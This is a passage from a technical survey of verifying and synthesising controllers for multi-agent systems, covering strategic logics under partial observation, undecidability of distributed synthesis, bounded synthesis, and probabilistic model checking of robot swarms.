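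For ATL with full observation, memory makes no difference to whether a coalition can reach a goal. A checker searches backwards from the goal states, adding each state where the coalition has a joint action whose every outcome is already in the set. The choice of action depends only on the current state.

This search goes wrong under partial observation. At the junction, it would add L because turning left works in L, and R because turning right works in R, although the robot cannot do both. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for agents without memory: guess a whole uniform strategy, delete every transition the strategy never uses, and check what remains with an ordinary CTL algorithm. Each check is quick, but there may be many strategies. An agent with three actions and 20 distinguishable observations has 3²⁰ strategies, about 3.5 billion.

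The table still understates the problem, because real tools read a compact description of the agents, which can generate exponentially many global states. He and colleagues measured complexity by the size of that description and found that ATL and ATL\* are equally hard for agents with partial observation and no memory. Both are complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems that take polynomial time if the program gets instant answers to questions that would take a nondeterministic machine exponential time. This corrects an earlier published result, which had placed them in the smaller class NEXP. A polynomial-time algorithm is provably impossible for the compact version, whereas one for the Δ₂P problem would be a major surprise but has not been ruled out.

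The choice between the objective and subjective readings also affects computational complexity, even for the simplest kind of formula, "the coalition can ensure φ at the next step". On the objective reading, only the actions in the current state matter, so uniformity imposes no constraint, and checking the formula for compact descriptions is PSPACE-complete. On the subjective reading, a single strategy has to work in every state that any member considers possible, and the same problem is P^NEXP-complete.

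### Why perfect recall makes it undecidable

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced the undecidability result, relying on an unpublished communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Others repeated it for years, but Dima and Ţiplea say in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) that no formal proof had appeared before theirs.

The proof turns any Turing machine (a program with finitely many rules and an unlimited tape) into a finite game for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that keeps "ok" true forever, written ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ok, exactly when the machine, started on a blank tape, never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts on a blank tape, so no algorithm can decide whether the formula holds in an arbitrary game of this kind.

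A finite game can represent an unlimited tape because each run represents only one part of it. Early in the run, agent 3 chooses that part, which can be the left edge, a cell, or a separator between cells. Together, the runs cover the whole tape. As a run moves towards its chosen part, it produces a signal at each cell and separator it reaches. Agent 1 sees only the cell signals, and agent 2 sees only the separator signals.

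| The run stands for | Cell signals, seen by agent 1 | Separator signals, seen by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left edge | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 cannot tell cell 1 from separator 1, and agent 2 cannot tell separator 1 from cell 2. These overlaps carry information along the tape. Suppose the machine's head is at cell 1 and its rule is to write a new symbol and move right:

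1. In the run for cell 1, agent 1 has to name the rule that the machine applies, because any other action leads to an error. The run then records the new symbol.
2. Agent 1 has to act the same way in the run for separator 1, which it cannot tell apart. Naming the rule there puts that run into a state where agent 2 must name the same rule next.
3. Agent 2 cannot tell the run for separator 1 from the run for cell 2, so it names the rule in both. The run for cell 2 then records that the head has arrived.

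One step of the machine therefore takes two steps of the game. The agents swap roles when the head moves left. If the machine halts, no rule applies to the cell under the head, and every action in that run leads to an error. If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 can compute each of its steps and name the right rules forever.

The strategies in the proof are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability to how the agents' observations interlock. The construction also needs memory, because the signals stop once a run has reached its place and an agent without memory would then lose count.

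### Ways round the theorem

Each way of making the question decidable removes something the construction uses. The simplest is to limit the agents' memory. An agent with a fixed amount of memory can be modelled as one without any by adding the memory to its local state. Any strategy found this way also solves the problem without the limit. However, a negative answer rules out only strategies within the limit, as the junction showed. No general formula can give a sufficient amount of memory, because it would make the undecidable problem decidable.

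Another option is to restrict who sees what. If all the members of a coalition have the same information, for example because they share every observation immediately, the problem is decidable even with perfect recall. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extend this to teams with hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. For example, a drone and two ground robots form such a hierarchy if the drone receives both robots' video and the second robot receives the first one's. Two robots that each see only their own end of the bridge do not form one, and neither do agents 1 and 2 in the undecidability proof.

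Earlier work had shown how to decide whether a team with hierarchical observation can win a game with a single LTL-like goal. Berthon and colleagues proved a transfer theorem that extends this result to ATL\* formulas, which can nest such questions inside one another. The algorithm starts with the innermost coalition operator, solves its game from every reachable state, uses a new proposition to mark the states where the coalition wins, and moves outwards. The theorem applies to any class of games for which the single-goal problem is decidable from every reachable state, including games in which the order of the hierarchy changes during a run or the hierarchy temporarily breaks down. It excludes teams whose members permanently hold different pieces of information, which are common in decentralised systems.

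Verification is decidable without any hierarchy when all actions are public. In many card games, the dealer deals the cards face down, but all the players see every later move. If each move has a fixed outcome, the players can be uncertain only about the starting state. There are finitely many possible starting states, and everyone can track where the public moves would have led from each one. A finite table can therefore hold everything relevant about the past: the current state for each possible start, and which starts each agent has ruled out. The decidability theorem for ATL\* appeared in a 2017 conference paper, *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*. The condition suits auctions and broadcast protocols better than robots, which often move out of one another's sight. It fails in the undecidability proof, where agent 3's early choices are hidden.

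### Upper and lower approximations

Approximation leaves the original question unchanged but sometimes fails to answer it. If a coalition has no winning strategy even when its members see everything, it has none with partial observation either. Checking the formula under full observation therefore gives an upper approximation, whose negative answers are reliable. A lower approximation searches only for strategies of a restricted kind, so its positive answers are reliable. If the upper check is positive and the lower one is negative, the question stays open.

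For a single agent that has to reach a goal it can recognise, a simple lower approximation corrects the backward search. It groups all the states that look alike to the agent, and adds a group only if one action leads from every state in it into the set found so far. Recording that action for each group gives a uniform strategy. At the junction with dead ends, no single turn works in both L and R, so the search adds neither.

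This search can also miss strategies that exist. Suppose states s₁ and s₂ look alike, and driving forward leads from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to the charger. Always driving forward succeeds from both states, but the search never adds the pair because a single step from s₁ does not reach the charger.

*Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) translates ATL formulas into formulas that a backward search can evaluate. Whenever the translation is true, so is the original. The search runs on the global model, so state explosion remains a problem. *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models* (2025) shows that the search can instead run on the agent's own model, which is exponentially smaller, because global states that look alike to an agent correspond to a single local state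 of that agent. So far the method works only for single agents with goals they can observe.

For agents with perfect recall, *An Abstraction-based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone) replaces the game with a simpler one under full observation and adds a third truth value, "undefined", for formulas whose truth the simpler game does not determine. *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) instead searches for parts of the original model in which the agents can tell all the states apart. It checks subformulas there, then tests the rest of the formula on the whole model with a temporal-logic checker. If the result is still inconclusive, monitors watch the running system. The procedure is sound and stays within 2EXPTIME, the same class as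 ATL\* with full observation and perfect recall, but it cannot be complete because the problem is undecidable.

### What current tools assume about observation

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) found only one public tool for ATL with partial observation, MCMAS, and noted that even MCMAS focused on strategies with full observation. There are more tools now, but they solve different problems. MCMAS-SLK extends MCMAS to strategy logic, whose formulas can refer to individual strategies by name. STV (StraTegic Verifier) is a family of checkers from the Polish Academy of Sciences, and *NatSTV* (2025) presents a recent member.

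| Tool | Observation | Memory | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL\*AS | full | perfect recall | exact |
| MCMAS-SLK | partial | none | exact |
| *NatSTV* | partial | none | a strategy it finds is real, but it may miss some |
| Tool of Catta and colleagues | partial | perfect recall | sound, but sometimes inconclusive |

The ATL\*AS checker assumes full observation even in its cybersecurity example, where the two defenders should not be able to see everything the attacker does. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli approximate this limited view by restricting the defenders' actions. When a defender monitors a server, it sees six yes-or-no flags about events there. A fixed rule converts the flags into a suspicion level of 0, 1 or 2 that determines which countermeasures the defender may use on that server.

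They then searched for the smallest shared budget with which the defenders could guarantee a clean server after 10 steps:

| Rule for setting suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional (normalised danger score) | 10 |
| Aggressive (maximum suspicion at any critical flag) | 12 |
| Conservative (weighted danger score with thresholds) | 14 |
| Diversity (number of different kinds of flag) | 14 |

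These budgets are probably too low. The restriction limits which actions a defender may take, but it can still choose among them based on the whole global state, including the attacker's position. Defenders limited to uniform strategies would need budgets at least as large.

The STV tools enforce uniformity because their strategies depend only on an agent's local state. One version uses model reductions, and *STV+AGR* (2022) splits the check into assume-guarantee parts. NatSTV searches for strategies that a person could follow. It expresses each strategy as an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and measures the strategy's complexity by the total length of the conditions.

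Its main test is a model of an election with several voters and one coercer. Each voter votes and then decides whether to show the coercer how, after which the coercer decides whether to punish that voter. One formula states that the coercer can punish a voter for disobeying. Another states that a voter can vote for a chosen candidate without the coercer knowing. The tests ran on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and a limit of two hours:

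| Voters | Building the model | Coercer's strategy: time | Coercer's strategy: length | Voter's strategy: time | Voter's strategy: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 s | under 0.01 s | 131 | under 0.01 s | 3 |
| 3 | 0.21 s | 0.15 s | 512 | 0.03 s | 3 |
| 4 | 5.89 s | 5.48 s | 1,831 | 0.05 s | 3 |
| 5 | 255 s | out of memory | – | 12.7 s | 3 |
| 6 | over 2 h | – | – | – | – |

The voter's strategy stays short because it doesn't depend on the other voters, whereas the coercer has to keep track of all of them. With five voters, the tool took 20 times as long to build the global model as to find the voter's strategy, and with six it never started searching for a strategy. Ordinary state explosion stopped the verification before the number of possible strategies could become a problem. The results were worse for vVote, a system used in the 2014 election in the Australian state of Victoria.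 Building the model took almost nine minutes with four voters and more than two hours with five.

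## Can correct local controllers be derived from the global specification?

Distributed synthesis is the problem of constructing local controllers that make a team of agents satisfy a global specification, or showing that none exist, given what each agent observes and which agents it can signal. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for a single agent that observes every input. They treated it as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the controller chooses the outputs, and a winning strategy is a correct controller. Solving this game for an LTL specification takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Synthesis for a team is harder because each controller can use only its own agent's information.

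Suppose two robots work in separate rooms, each with a lamp that is green or red, and the specification requires the lamps to match at all times. Two controllers that always show green satisfy it. If robot 1's lamp must also be red exactly when somebody is pressing a button in its room, and the robots cannot communicate, no controllers satisfy both requirements, because robot 2 would have to match a colour it cannot predict. If the robots can send messages that take one step to arrive, the task becomes possible once the specification lets both lamps react one step late. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) uses the same idea for a connection that changes from round to round. In one of its examples, the agents divide time into blocks and react to each block at the start of the next, when both know everything that happened in it.

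### Two agents that cannot communicate

The lamp example is easy to settle, but Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL specification, whether two agents that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate can satisfy it. As *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) explains, the proof uses a specification that forces both agents to output the complete run of a Turing machine.

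Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, give a version of the proof in which the environment sends each agent a start signal at a time of its choosing. Neither agent sees the other's signal or output. A configuration of the machine consists of its tape contents, its head position and its internal state. The specification has two main rules:

- Each agent stays idle until its start signal. It then writes out the machine's first configuration, its second configuration, and after that a series of further configurations.
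- If the agents start writing two configurations at the same time, and one is the successor of the other, the next two configurations they write must be related in the same way.

LTL can express the second rule because a Turing machine changes its tape only near the head, so comparing two configurations symbol by symbol requires remembering only a few symbols. Suppose agent 2 receives its signal exactly one configuration later than agent 1, and K₁, K₂, … are the machine's true configurations:

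| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | ? |
| Agent 2 | idle | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ |

From the second block onwards, agent 1 must write the successor of the configuration agent 2 is writing. If both agents get the first three configurations right, agent 1 must therefore write K₄ in block 4. Agent 1 does not know when agent 2 started, so it must write K₄ whenever it reaches that point. The same argument applies with the agents swapped, and repeating it shows that both must write the machine's whole run correctly.

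Finally, the specification requires both agents to keep returning to the idle symbol, which also marks the end of the machine's run. Suitable controllers exist exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for distributed synthesis would solve the halting problem. The agents here are unsure of each other's timing, whereas in the undecidability proof for ATL each agent was unsure which part of the tape a run represented.

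Letting the agents see each other's outputs does not help. Finkbeiner and Schewe have the environment give each agent a secret key, and change the specification so that it applies to the decrypted outputs. Each agent can then read the other's symbols without learning what they mean.

### Information forks

Finkbeiner and Schewe also showed that synthesis is decidable if and only if the communication network has no information fork. A network has an information fork if two agents whose controllers are still missing each receive information from the environment, directly or through other agents, that the other cannot deduce.

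```
Pipeline (decidable):  environment → agent 1 → agent 2 → agent 3
Fork (undecidable):    agent 1 ← environment → agent 2
```

In the pipeline, agent 2 receives only what agent 1 sends it, so agent 1 knows everything agent 2 sees and, because the controllers are fixed in advance, can work out everything agent 2 will do. This ranks the agents from best to worst informed. The synthesis algorithm first solves the problem as if the best-informed agent controlled all the agents. It then removes the agents in order of rank, each time keeping only the solutions that the remaining agents can carry out with what they know.

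Each removal can make the problem exponentially larger, so every extra agent adds another exponential to the running time. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) credits Peterson and Reif with showing in 1979 that this growth is unavoidable.

A small change to the network can create or remove a fork, and checking a network for forks is quick. If the environment also sends agent 1's input to agent 2, agent 2 has all of agent 1's information and the fork disappears. A ring of five agents that pass signals both ways, with one agent receiving the environment's signals, has a fork between the two agents farthest from the source. Each can receive information from its own side of the ring that the other does not. A ring of four agents has no fork, and writing the controller for one of the two farthest agents by hand removes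 the fork from the ring of five. Finkbeiner and Schewe therefore expected synthesis to be useful in maintenance, where engineers change a few controllers and leave the rest alone.

The criterion assumes that each agent may have its own controller and that the specification can relate any agents to each other. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that synthesis can be undecidable even without a fork if all the agents must run the same controller. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann, 2017) reports that more networks become decidable if each requirement concerns only one agent's inputs and outputs. Berwanger and colleagues proved that synthesis is also decidable when the ranking is not permanent, provided that every run returns to a ranked situation infinitely often and the specification depends only on what all the agents observe.

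### Messages that may not arrive

These networks have fixed, reliable connections, which moving robots often lack. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study two agents that exchange messages in rounds. In each round, each agent receives a private input, sends the other everything it knows, and chooses an output. At least one of the two messages always arrives. An agent that receives no message can conclude that its own got through, but an agent that receives one doesn't know whether its own did.

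Since agents without a common source of information caused the earlier undecidability, one might expect full histories to solve the problem. Bollig and colleagues proved that synthesis is still undecidable, even if the agents have no private inputs at all. After one round there are three possible histories, which form a chain:

```
only agent 2 hears — both hear — only agent 1 hears
```

Agent 2 cannot tell the first two histories apart, and agent 1 cannot tell the last two apart. Each further round replaces every history with three and the chain stays connected, so the chain has 3ʳ histories after r rounds.

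The proof uses this chain to store the counters of a counter machine like the one in the parameterised case. The specification makes the agents mark some of the histories, and a counter has the value c when the marked share is 3⁻ᶜ:

| Round | Possible histories | Operation | Marked histories | Share | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | start | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | add one | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
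| 3 | 27 | add one | 3 | 1/9 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | subtract one | 27 | 1/3 | 1 |

An LTL formula applies to one run at a time, so it cannot count the marked histories directly. But neighbouring histories look the same to one of the agents, which must produce the same output in both. If the formula requires the two agents to name the same machine state in every run, they must name the same state in all the histories in the chain. Their outputs similarly pass a running total along the chain, which enforces the right number of marks. Controllers exist exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for machines with two counters.

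### Why consensus matters

In the consensus problem, two agents each propose a value, and both must permanently decide on the same one of those values. They cannot do this within any fixed number of rounds if the possible histories form an unbroken chain, in which each pair of neighbouring histories looks the same to one of the agents. Neighbouring histories must then lead to the same decision, so the decision must be the same along the whole chain. But if agent 1 proposes red and agent 2 proposes green, the decisions at the two ends must differ. At one end, agent 1 has heard nothing and must decide on red, because agent 2 might have proposed red too. At the other end, agent 2 must decide on green for the same reason.

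Now suppose exactly one message arrives in each round. This removes the middle history and so breaks the chain. Both agents know whose message got through, so they can agree on that agent's proposal after one round.

Bollig and colleagues proved that this determines whether synthesis is decidable. Their theorem covers every restriction on message loss that a finite automaton can describe, as long as at least one message arrives per round. Synthesis is decidable if and only if the agents can solve consensus repeatedly in bounded time, meaning that after any possible beginning they can reach consensus again within a fixed number of rounds. This has some odd consequences:

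| What the agents can rely on | Synthesis |
|---|---|
| Exactly one message arrives per round | decidable |
| At least one arrives per round | undecidable |
| At least one arrives per round, and both arrive in every third round | decidable |
| At least one arrives per round, and from some unknown round on, both always do | undecidable |
| At least one arrives per round, and both agents learn which | decidable |

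The second link delivers at least as many messages as the first, yet it makes the problem undecidable because the agents are less certain about what has arrived. (The last row comes from the earlier work on dynamic links, which assumed that both agents learn immediately which messages arrived.)

These chains also define common knowledge, so in an unbroken chain the agents never gain common knowledge of which messages arrived. When the agents can solve consensus repeatedly, the chain keeps breaking into pieces, and they have common knowledge of which piece contains the actual history. All the histories in a piece agree on what one of the agents knew a fixed number of rounds earlier, and the other agent has heard from it since. The team therefore has a delayed version of the ranking that makes pipelines solvable, although the top-ranked agent may change.

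Bollig and colleagues supplement their written proofs of the undecidability theorem, the full characterisation and the lemmas about consensus with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. Only the written paper supports the complexity bounds. For a fixed link of the decidable kind, synthesis takes at most quadruply exponential time and is at least as hard as the doubly exponential single-agent problem. The algorithm constructs computable controllers, but the paper does not claim that they need only finite memory.

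The researchers had first conjectured that the problem was decidable. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra produced the counter-machine proof after weeks of prompting. Without using AI, the researchers worked out the connection with consensus.

### Searching for small controllers

Undecidability means no algorithm works for every specification, but many individual specifications have simple solutions. Bounded synthesis looks for these by limiting the number of states each controller may have. As Jacobs and colleagues describe it, the method translates the question into logical constraints and gives them to a solver. Any solution to the constraints describes the controllers. If there is none, the program raises the limit and tries again. The method works for any network, with or without a fork.

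Suppose the two robots at the bridge are numbered but can see neither each other nor a marker. If each has only two states, "waiting" and "on the bridge", it can either enter whenever it is waiting or never enter. If both enter, they meet, and otherwise at least one never crosses. With three states, robot 2 can have a second waiting state that it uses only once, at the start. Robot 1 then enters immediately, robot 2 enters one step later, and both alternate between waiting and crossing forever without meeting. If the specification also requires the bridge to be empty for a step between crossings, three states are too few but four are enough.

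If no solution exists, the program may keep raising the limit forever. This would happen with the two identical robots at the bridge without a marker, even though their symmetry rules out every controller. Searching can show that no solution exists only if somebody has proved an upper limit on the size of controller needed. Berwanger and colleagues also point out that some problems have solutions that no finite-state controller can implement, and bounded synthesis cannot find those.

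Trying every controller quickly becomes impractical as the limit on the number of states increases. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are 64 ways to fill in a two-state controller, 5,832 for three states and 1,048,576 for four. Two agents with four states each have about 10¹² possible pairs of controllers. A constraint solver can reject many of these combinations at once.

### Splitting a formula between robots

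For some specifications, a planner can produce one run for the whole team and give each robot its own part. Robots working in parallel do not control the order of each other's actions, so Chen, Ding and Belta (2011), in *Synthesis of Distributed Control and Communication Schemes from Global LTL Specifications*, require the formula to be trace-closed. This means that if a run satisfies the formula, so does every reordering that keeps each robot's own events in the same order. An event that several robots carry out together counts as an event of each robot involved.

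Their program checks this by searching for a run that satisfies the formula but has a reordering that does not. If no such run exists, the program looks for a satisfying run that the robots can physically carry out, then gives each robot its own events. The team then satisfies the formula regardless of the order in which the independent events happen.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three miniature cars in a model town. Service requests at five car parks needed different cars:

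| Request | Cars needed |
|---|---|
| H1 | 1, 2 and 3 together |
| H2 | 1 and 2 together |
| L1, L2, L3 | 1, 2 and 3 respectively |

The specification was trace-closed and required the cars to service H2 infinitely often, to service H1 and afterwards either L3 or both L1 and L2, and to avoid one intersection until they had serviced H1. In the resulting plan, all three cars meet to service H1. Car 3 then services L3 and stops, while cars 1 and 2 keep servicing H2 together. The cars coordinate only at the shared requests. A desktop computer calculated the plan in advance, so the cars did not need a central controller while driving.

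The method can miss solutions. "Service L1 before L3" is not trace-closed, because cars 1 and 3 might act in either order. The cars could still guarantee it by servicing L1 before they all meet for H1, and L3 afterwards. The method would reject the formula at the start because it does not look for a more restrictive formula that is trace-closed. State explosion also remains a problem, since the search combines the automata of all the robots.

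Compositional synthesis avoids some of this by constructing each controller separately, under assumptions about the others. These assumptions can be contracts about behaviour, but an agent may only need its neighbour to pass on some information. Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses, in *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication*, state the assumptions as information-flow requirements. For a delivery team, such a requirement might specify that robot 2 eventually learns which room robot 1 has chosen, but not what signal robot 1 uses.

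### Plans for a fixed number of steps

If the team acts for only a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable but still hard. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which actions and observations have random outcomes, each agent acts on its own observations, and the team tries to reach a given expected total reward. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts four times has to choose an action for each of 15 possible observation histories. That gives 32,768 strategies, or about a billion pairs for two agents. If each agent acts five times, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that, with two or more agents and no more steps than the model has states, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class in which even checking a proposed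 solution may take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve it in general. With a single agent, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Checking the formula and the model

A synthesis program guarantees that its controllers satisfy the formula in the model, so mistakes in either can carry over into the controllers. In the car experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to allow L1 and L2 in either order, and wrote this option as F(L1 ∧ L2). But only one request can be true at each position of a run in their model, so L1 ∧ L2 is never true. The correct formula would have been F L1 ∧ F L2. The program still found a plan because the cars could service L3 instead, so its success did not reveal the mistake. Checking whether each option was possible on its own would have revealed it.

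A satisfiable formula can also be too weak. For example, G(request → F response) allows the wait for a response to grow without limit from one request to the next. Jacobs and colleagues study a logic that requires the wait to stay within some fixed limit, which the engineer doesn't have to choose. They proved that, for agents that act in step, synthesis from this logic is decidable for every class of networks where LTL synthesis is decidable.

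The model of the cars assumes that communication always works and that each driving command leads to exactly one place. At a shared request, a car broadcasts its arrival and waits until it has received broadcasts from all the others. If a broadcast got lost and the sender did not repeat it, a car could wait forever, and the synthesised plan would no longer satisfy the specification. An engineer can check the finished controllers for this kind of failure by adding message loss to the model and running an ordinary model checker on the same formula.

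## What can be proved when behaviour is random?

Without probabilities, the modeller must add a fairness condition before a model checker can prove that a message eventually gets through an unreliable channel. If engineers know that the channel loses each message independently with probability 0.1, they can also prove that three attempts all fail with probability 0.001, and that a sender that keeps trying succeeds with probability 1.

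Sensor errors, wear and weather also have frequencies that engineers can measure, and some algorithms, such as Alpha, tell robots to turn at random. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, built a probabilistic model of a suborbital rocket from flight data for this reason. The specification then has to include a probability. For example, "with probability at least 0.99, the swarm gathers within 50 steps" becomes

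P≥0.99 [F≤50 gathered].

Randomness can also make a task possible. Two identical robots at a bridge without a marker cannot share it under any deterministic rule. They can share it if each has a lamp and, while both wait, tosses a coin to set its lamp to red or green. If the lamps differ, the robot with the green lamp crosses. Otherwise both toss again. The robots never meet on the bridge. In some runs the lamps match forever and nobody crosses, so the liveness formulas GF B1 and GF B2 fail in the ordinary sense. But those runs have probability 0, so each robot crosses infinitely often with probability 1.

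### The bridge as a Markov chain

A Markov chain has a set of states, an initial state, and a probability t(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1, and the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Suppose the robots have no lamps, and each waiting robot enters with probability p when the bridge looks empty. From (W,W), both enter and collide with probability p². Exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither does with probability (1 − p)². A robot that enters alone leaves at the next step, while the other sees an occupied bridge and waits, so the team returns to (W,W).

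Let c be the probability that the robots, starting from (W,W), ever collide. Either they collide at once or they come back to (W,W) and face the same risk again:

c = p² + (1 − p²)c.

This simplifies to p²c = p², so c = 1 for every p above 0. (If p = 0, every c solves the equation, and the correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.) Making the robots more cautious only postpones the collision:

| p | Collision within 50 steps | Average steps to a collision | Collision at some time |
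|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 6 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 118 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 10,198 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1,001,998 | 100% |

A requirement that covers a limited number of steps is therefore easier to meet. For example, the probability of no collision within 50 steps is at least 0.99 as long as p is at most about 0.014.

### Choices that have no probability

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model a system in which the probabilities of some events are unknown. Suppose robot 2 still enters with probability 0.1, but a person drives robot 1 and may enter the empty bridge or wait. Each state of an MDP has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler is a rule that chooses the action based on the run so far. Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which an event has a single probability. A model checker can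 compute the largest and smallest values of this probability over all schedulers, written Pmax and Pmin.

If the driver always waits, the robots never collide. If the driver enters at every opportunity, there are 25 chances of a collision in 50 steps, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. No other way of driving is worse, so the probability lies between 0 and 93%.

In a model of a team, the scheduler often also chooses which agent moves next. Its choices can depend on the whole global state, whereas the behaviour of real agents and their surroundings usually cannot, so Pmax may be higher than the actual risk of a failure but is never lower.

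### PRISM and counting

PRISM, a model checker by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker, computes such probabilities. Its input language describes each step as a condition followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. The random bridge takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
const double p = 0.1;
module Bridge
  on : [0..2] init 0;
  [] on=0 -> p*p : (on'=2) + 2*p*(1-p) : (on'=1)
             + (1-p)*(1-p) : (on'=0);
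  [] on>0 -> 1 : (on'=0);
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F<=50 on=2 ]` asks for the probability of a collision within 50 steps.

The variable `on` counts the robots on the bridge, so (B,W) and (W,B) become a single state. This is a counting abstraction, which records how many robots are in each local state but not which ones. Suppose 20 robots can each be resting, searching for food, heading towards food or returning with it. There are 4²⁰ global states, about 1.1 trillion, but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. If all 20 are resting and each independently leaves the nest with probability 0.5, a single transition with probability 18% covers every way that exactly 10 can leave.

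The reduction keeps every probability exact because robots in the same local state behave alike, but it loses the robots' identities. Following one robot requires storing its state separately and counting the other 19, which gives 6,160 states. Even without this tracking, the number of states grows with the team, to about 168 million for 1,000 robots.

Savas Konur, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher used PRISM in 2012 to analyse a swarm of foraging robots, which leave a nest to find food and bring it back. They modelled the robots as probabilistic state machines and stated the requirements in PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, according to the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues. The study's results apply to swarms of a fixed size.

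### Probabilities for swarms of any size

Whether a bound on a probability holds for every number of robots is undecidable in general, because the ordinary parameterised problem, itself undecidable, is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, developed a method that settles some cases. They start from the abstraction that tracks a few robots individually and records only which local states the others occupy. Suppose each robot tosses a coin until it gets heads and then becomes ready, and all the robots set off together once everyone is ready. If all the untracked robots are still tossing, the abstraction offers two kinds of move:

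- In a "grow" move, other robots are still tossing too. With probability ½ the set becomes {tossing, ready}, and otherwise it stays the same.
- In a "shrink" move, only one untracked robot was tossing. With probability ½ the set becomes {ready}, and otherwise it stays the same.

The scheduler chooses the kind of move, and the coin decides the outcome. Lomuscio and Pirovano proved that for every scheduler of a real team, the abstraction has a scheduler that gives each abstract run the total probability of the real runs it represents. Pmax in the abstraction is therefore at least as high as in any larger team. If a failure has probability at most 0.01 in the abstraction, the same bound holds for all those teams, and a direct check covers the smallest ones. Requiring that something good happen with probability at least 0.99 is the same as requiring that the probability of it not happening be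 at most 0.01.

The method cannot prove that the coin-tossing robots eventually set off, although a real team of any size does so with probability 1. The abstract scheduler can choose "grow" forever, as if there were always another robot still tossing, so Pmin is 0. A failed check of this kind neither proves nor disproves the property. The non-probabilistic method could sometimes resolve such failures by finding a cutoff, but in 2022 Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for probabilistic systems.

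### What the experiments bounded

Lomuscio and Pirovano implemented the method in PSV-CA, a tool built on PRISM, and tried it on a foraging swarm. A resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. For any number of robots, they bounded the probability of bringing two units of food to the nest in fewer than k steps:

| k | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
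|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability is at most | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

These are upper bounds on how well the swarm can do, so they do not guarantee that it finds any food. They also depend on an unusual measure of time, because only one robot acts at each step of the model, while a hundred real robots would act in parallel and do far more in the same period. No useful lower bound is possible here for large swarms, because the scheduler could give every step to a robot that has not moved yet, and then no robot would get home with food.

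The abstract model for this experiment had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build on a laptop. Larger versions exceeded the 150-second limit.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) extends the method to swarms with several types of robot. In one example, robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor whose reading differs from the true position by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 0.2. These robots stop when their sensor reads 20 or more, and signal the robots without sensors to stop too.

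Adding sensors makes this swarm less reliable, because a single wrong reading can stop everyone too early. At position 18, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2. If each sensor takes one reading there, the chance of a false signal is 20% with one sensor and 79% with seven. For any number of robots, the abstraction gave a maximum failure probability of 1. This bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1, but it is consistent with a risk that approaches certainty as the swarm grows. For seven robots with sensors, the tool built an exact model with 15.7 million states in about 190 seconds and took another 770 seconds to compute the probability.

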